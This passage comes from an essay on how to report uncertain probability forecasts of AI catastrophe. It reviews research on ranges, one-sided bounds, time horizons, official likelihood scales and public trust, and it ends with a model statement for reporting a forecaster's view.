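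Some readers make a more serious mistake and take one end of the range as the answer. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic about a chemical in drinking water. Participants read that the chance of cancer was most likely 1 in a million, but could be as low as zero or as high as 10 in a million. About half thought the highest number was correct. In two other studies that Hart and colleagues reviewed, about a fifth of participants focused on an extreme value.

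Readers can also take a range to be narrower than reported. In *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, people read experts' climate projections and then gave their own upper and lower bounds. When the experts disagreed and were imprecise, the typical reader's range was about a third narrower than the experts'. So a writer who reports the envelope of several forecasters' ranges should expect readers to underestimate its width.

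Readers can also interpret a bare range according to their hopes or fears. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people's worldviews affected which values in a range they thought likely. Skill with numbers and general reasoning ability didn't explain the effect, which weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. Given Geoffrey Hinton's range of 10% to 20%, readers can take 20% if they distrust AI companies or 10% if they think the subject is hype, without misquoting him.

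Giving a central figure with the range makes readers less likely to choose whichever end suits their existing views. In an older experiment that Hart and colleagues describe, people's environmental attitudes predicted how risky they thought a hazard was when the two ends of the range came from sources with opposite biases. Attitudes predicted it less well when the range was centred on a best estimate. But a writer shouldn't invent a central figure for two camps that really do disagree, such as the 20% and 0.12% groups in the adversarial collaboration, even though some readers will then pick the side they already favoured.

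### Whether a range costs trust

Scientists and journalists often leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, some saw it with a range, and others saw it with a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

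Across the four experiments, adding a range slightly lowered trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, and hardly changed trust in the source. The vague sentence lowered trust more, by 0.55 standard deviations for the number and 0.21 for the source. The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Readers whose version of an article gave unemployment as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as readers who saw only "3.9%".

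Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same among 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who catch COVID-19 need hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale but had no significant effect on trust in the people who produced it.

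Leaving out the central figure seems riskier for readers' trust than including the range. In one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, people trusted a reported fall in unemployment of "between 17,000 and 215,000" less than a plain figure of 116,000. When the article gave both the 116,000 and a range, trust didn't fall measurably. This is a problem for Ruth, because her honest answer is a range with no central figure.

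Doubling or halving the width of the range didn't change how uncertain people thought the number was, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with. Readers may therefore miss the difference between "10 to 20%" and "5 to 50%" unless the writer explains that the second is unusually wide.

Most of this evidence concerns official statistics, which rest on data more directly than forecasts of AI catastrophe do. The closest test is a second study by Kerr and colleagues, in which 2,309 British adults read about average daily COVID-19 deaths in either the past week or the coming one. A range didn't significantly reduce trust in either case, but a result for a one-week forecast may not hold for a forecast about 2056.

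Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010), in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, found that people judging a forecast in hindsight tended to blame the source less and find it more credible if it had given a range. That should reassure honest forecasters, but it also rewards making ranges wider than necessary.

### How people hear "more than 10%"

Hohle and Teigen (2018), in *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance*, studied probability bounds in three experiments with climate forecasts. People thought of reasons an event might happen when a forecast put its probability "over" some number, and more often thought of reasons it might not when the forecast said "under". They could also take the wording as a sign that the chance was rising or falling.

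Most people also assume that the real estimate is close to the bound, even though "over 30%" could mean anything up to 100%. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, explains this with the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational rule that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs. Listeners therefore expect someone whose estimate is 40% to give a closer bound than "more than 10%".

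Many readers therefore probably took Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" to mean a little over 10% and perhaps rising. Dropping "more than" from a headline may hardly change the number readers have in mind, but it removes the hint that the probability may be rising. The choice of bound can also slant a report. A forecaster who puts the probability at 7% can truthfully say "more than 5%", which sounds like a warning, or "less than 10%", which sounds reassuring. Hart and colleagues recommend giving both bounds, although they found no study that compared a one-sided bound with a full range.

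Readers look for trends in revised forecasts. A 30% chance seems closer if it rose from 20% than if it fell from 40%, and people tend to expect the next revision to go the same way. This is a particular problem for rolling forecasts. When Jon's 30-year risk rose from 15% to 23% because the period had moved forward, his forecast for the original deadline fell to 13%. Anyone reporting the change should give both numbers and explain that Jon's view of AI hadn't changed.

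### One year or thirty

The same risk seems greater when it is stated over a longer period. In 1978 Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told people the risk of driving either per trip or over a lifetime. The chance of dying was about 1 in 3.5 million on one trip and 1 in 100 over fifty years of driving. Of those who saw the figures for a trip, 10% said the information would make them use seat belts more, compared with 39% of those who saw the lifetime figures. In 2006 Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher reported a similar effect for floods. People who read about the risk over 30 years perceived more danger than those who read about the risk over one year.

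The choice between the two forms matters because readers usually can't convert between them in their heads. In a 1990 study of contraception, Harriet Shaklee and Fischhoff found that people tended to underestimate how much the risk of pregnancy builds up over several years. Readers who see only a yearly risk of AI catastrophe will probably make the same mistake. The opposite mistake is to ignore the period, as the ordinary forecasters did when they gave the Syrian government almost the same chance of falling within three months as within six.

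At a constant rate, "0.54% a year" and "15% within 30 years" are the same claim, but the first sounds negligible and the second alarming, so neither wording is neutral. It is usually best to state the risk over the period that matches the decision. A regulator comparing AI with a nuclear plant needs the yearly figure, while a government considering a treaty meant to last for decades needs the cumulative one.

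For a general audience, I would report the cumulative probability for at least two deadlines. Forecasters normally give these numbers themselves, so the writer doesn't have to assume how the risk changes from year to year, and readers don't have to compound yearly figures. A yearly figure can follow if the text labels it as the writer's own conversion.

Ratios need similar care. LEAP's median expert considers an AI catastrophe by 2050 five times as likely if progress is rapid. That ratio is accurate, but "5% rather than 1%" is clearer. Hart and colleagues cite evidence that a relative figure still sways people when the absolute figures are given with it. Readers shown a yearly and a cumulative figure together may likewise be swayed more by one of them.

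### What official scales do with a 15% chance

Many official bodies use a fixed list of terms, each with a range of probabilities. The table shows where a 15% chance falls on six scales, including those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and NATO.

| Scale | Term or score for 15% | Range it covers |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | unlikely | 0–33% |
| EFSA | unlikely | 10–33% |
| NATO | unlikely | 10–40% |
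| US intelligence | very unlikely | 5–20% |
| UK intelligence | highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| UK National Risk Register, 2023 | 4 out of 5 | 5–25% |

One part of the British government would therefore describe a probability as "highly unlikely" while another gave the same probability its second-highest likelihood score. Both make sense in context, since the register covers disasters, for which 15% is a high probability. But a reader who sees only the phrase will get a very different impression from one who sees only the score.

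David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's probability terms by asking people what probabilities they thought the terms meant. The answers often fell outside the official ranges, too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones. Showing people the official table helped only slightly. Printing the numbers next to the words each time worked better, and a later study in 24 countries supported this.

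The intelligence scales have similar problems. *Verbal probabilities* found that people's understanding of "roughly even chance" matched the American scale almost perfectly, but their understanding of "likely" and "unlikely" matched it less well. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* points out that "realistic possibility" officially means a 40 to 50% chance in Britain. The phrase often appears in headlines, and readers without the official scale could easily take it to mean any chance worth mentioning. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges, so no term covers 22%.

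The choice of words can also push readers towards a decision. In an experiment that Teigen describes, participants read about a patient considering a new treatment for migraine. Nearly all of them recommended it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain", although people take both phrases to mean a chance of roughly 30 to 35%. "Unlikely" is especially risky, because many people use it for things that never happen. In another experiment, "unlikely (20% chance)" still had this effect, but "20% chance (unlikely)" did not. A writer who has to use an official term should therefore put the number first.

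The IPCC also rates its confidence in a finding separately, from very low to very high, according to the evidence and how far experts agree. A finding can be extremely likely even when confidence in it is low, though some dispute this. In the Syrian reactor case, for example, the CIA's director thought a weapons programme almost certain but had little evidence of any part of it besides the reactor. Separate ratings are useful, but "low confidence" is as vague as "unlikely", and a reader may take it to mean that the probability is low. Under American intelligence rules, analysts should not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. For AI, it is clearer to say what the evidence is and how far the estimate might move.

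EFSA comes closest to that. It tells its staff never to replace a numerical probability with words, and *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* defines a range of probabilities as the range in which the assessors think the probability would fall if they took more time to specify it precisely. This definition suits Owen well and is close to a statement of resilience, but it doesn't suit Ruth, who doubts that more time would give her a single figure.

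EFSA's advice on framing works less well for AI. EFSA recommends telling the public how certain experts are of the more likely outcome, so Owen's 15% would become "85% certain that AI will not cause a catastrophe by the end of 2056". That is accurate, but it draws attention away from the danger, just as "15%" alone draws attention to it, so a report can give both figures.

The National Risk Register uses fixed periods, which makes its entries easier to compare. The 2023 edition used five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for deliberate attacks. At a constant rate, a 15% chance over 30 years is 2.7% over five, which lowers the score from 4 to 3. Because the two periods differ, equal scores can represent different yearly risks. A 5% chance is about 1% a year over five years but 2.5% a year over two, so an AI accident and an AI-assisted attack with the same score wouldn't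 be equally likely in a given year.

### What the public heard in September 2026

The public heard Hubinger's figure without a central estimate, an upper bound or an explanation of how firm it was. Researchers who use "10%" as shorthand for deep uncertainty may feel misunderstood when the public hears it like a safety warning about a plane, the comparison Axios drew.

That defence is only partly right. A credence of 10% is still 10% when the person holding it is very unsure, and someone who wouldn't board a plane with a known 10% risk has no obvious reason to board one whose risk is uncertain but averages 10%. If a researcher means only "I can't rule it out", 10% is the wrong number to give. The public more likely went wrong by treating the figure as firmer than it was, like an engineer's estimate from test flights. Another week of argument could hardly change a good engineering estimate,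 but it might change a researcher's p(doom) considerably.

Polls taken afterwards show concern but can't show how people understood the number. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a POLITICO survey of 2,064 American adults from 13 to 15 September. In it, 17% of respondents called it almost certain that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The question had no deadline and the answers had no numbers, so someone who accepted Hubinger's 10% could have chosen either "moderate" or "significant".

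The article concludes that belief in the danger had risen, but the two polls it cites asked different questions, so they don't show whether opinion went up or down. In the YouGov survey from October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. A person can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely, and if we count only the September answers of "almost certain" and "significant", the figure is 37%, which is lower than 53%.

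People's policy preferences were less extreme than the word "panic" suggests. In the POLITICO poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to carry on. On 18 September, two days after that poll was published, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Someone who understood the 10% could reasonably hold these views, so the alarm alone isn't evidence of a misunderstanding.

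### A model statement

Suppose Owen has also given forecasts for two earlier dates. A full report of his view could read:

> On 31 December 2026, the forecaster Owen put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by the end of 2056 at 15%, which leaves an 85% chance that it will not. He gave 1% by the end of 2031 and 4% by the end of 2036. He defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years because of something an AI system did or helped someone do. The figures allow for whatever governments and companies may do to prevent it. They are his judgement, not a measured rate. He expects that another week's work would leave his figure for 2056 between 10% and 20%, and he thinks no value in that range is more likely than another.

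The headline "Forecaster sees 15% chance of AI catastrophe by end of 2056" keeps the number, the event and the deadline. It leaves out the range, but a headline with only "10 to 20%" would leave readers to choose a number themselves.

The first sentence of a report on Ruth's view would give 10 to 20% for catastrophe and 80 to 90% for no catastrophe. The last would say that she sees no grounds for choosing a figure inside the range. Readers may trust this format a little less, but adding a single estimate of 15% would misrepresent her.

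Experiments support some features of the statement better than others.

| Feature | Evidence | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A central figure with the range | Dieckmann and colleagues found that it changes how people picture the range; van der Bles and colleagues found little loss of trust | That this holds for personal forecasts about AI |
| An explanation of the range | Motivated reading weakens when the meaning is clear | The wording about a week's work |
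| Two bounds instead of "more than" | Hohle and Teigen found that single bounds suggest a direction | That a full range corrects this |
| Several deadlines | One period alone can make a risk seem large or small | That three deadlines work better than one |
| Both 15% and 85% | Framing affects which outcome people think about | That giving both restores the balance |
| The event, condition and start date | None of these experiments tested them | That readers will use them; the forecast is ambiguous without them |

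Owen's probabilities themselves are judgements too, and no way of presenting them makes them more reliable.

Most of the experiments measured what people believed or felt after reading a number. Hart and colleagues found only one that explicitly asked participants what the forecast itself said. Writers can test their own drafts this way by asking a few people outside the field what Owen thinks might happen, by when, and how likely he thinks it is. If someone answers "20%" or "any day now", the draft needs revision.
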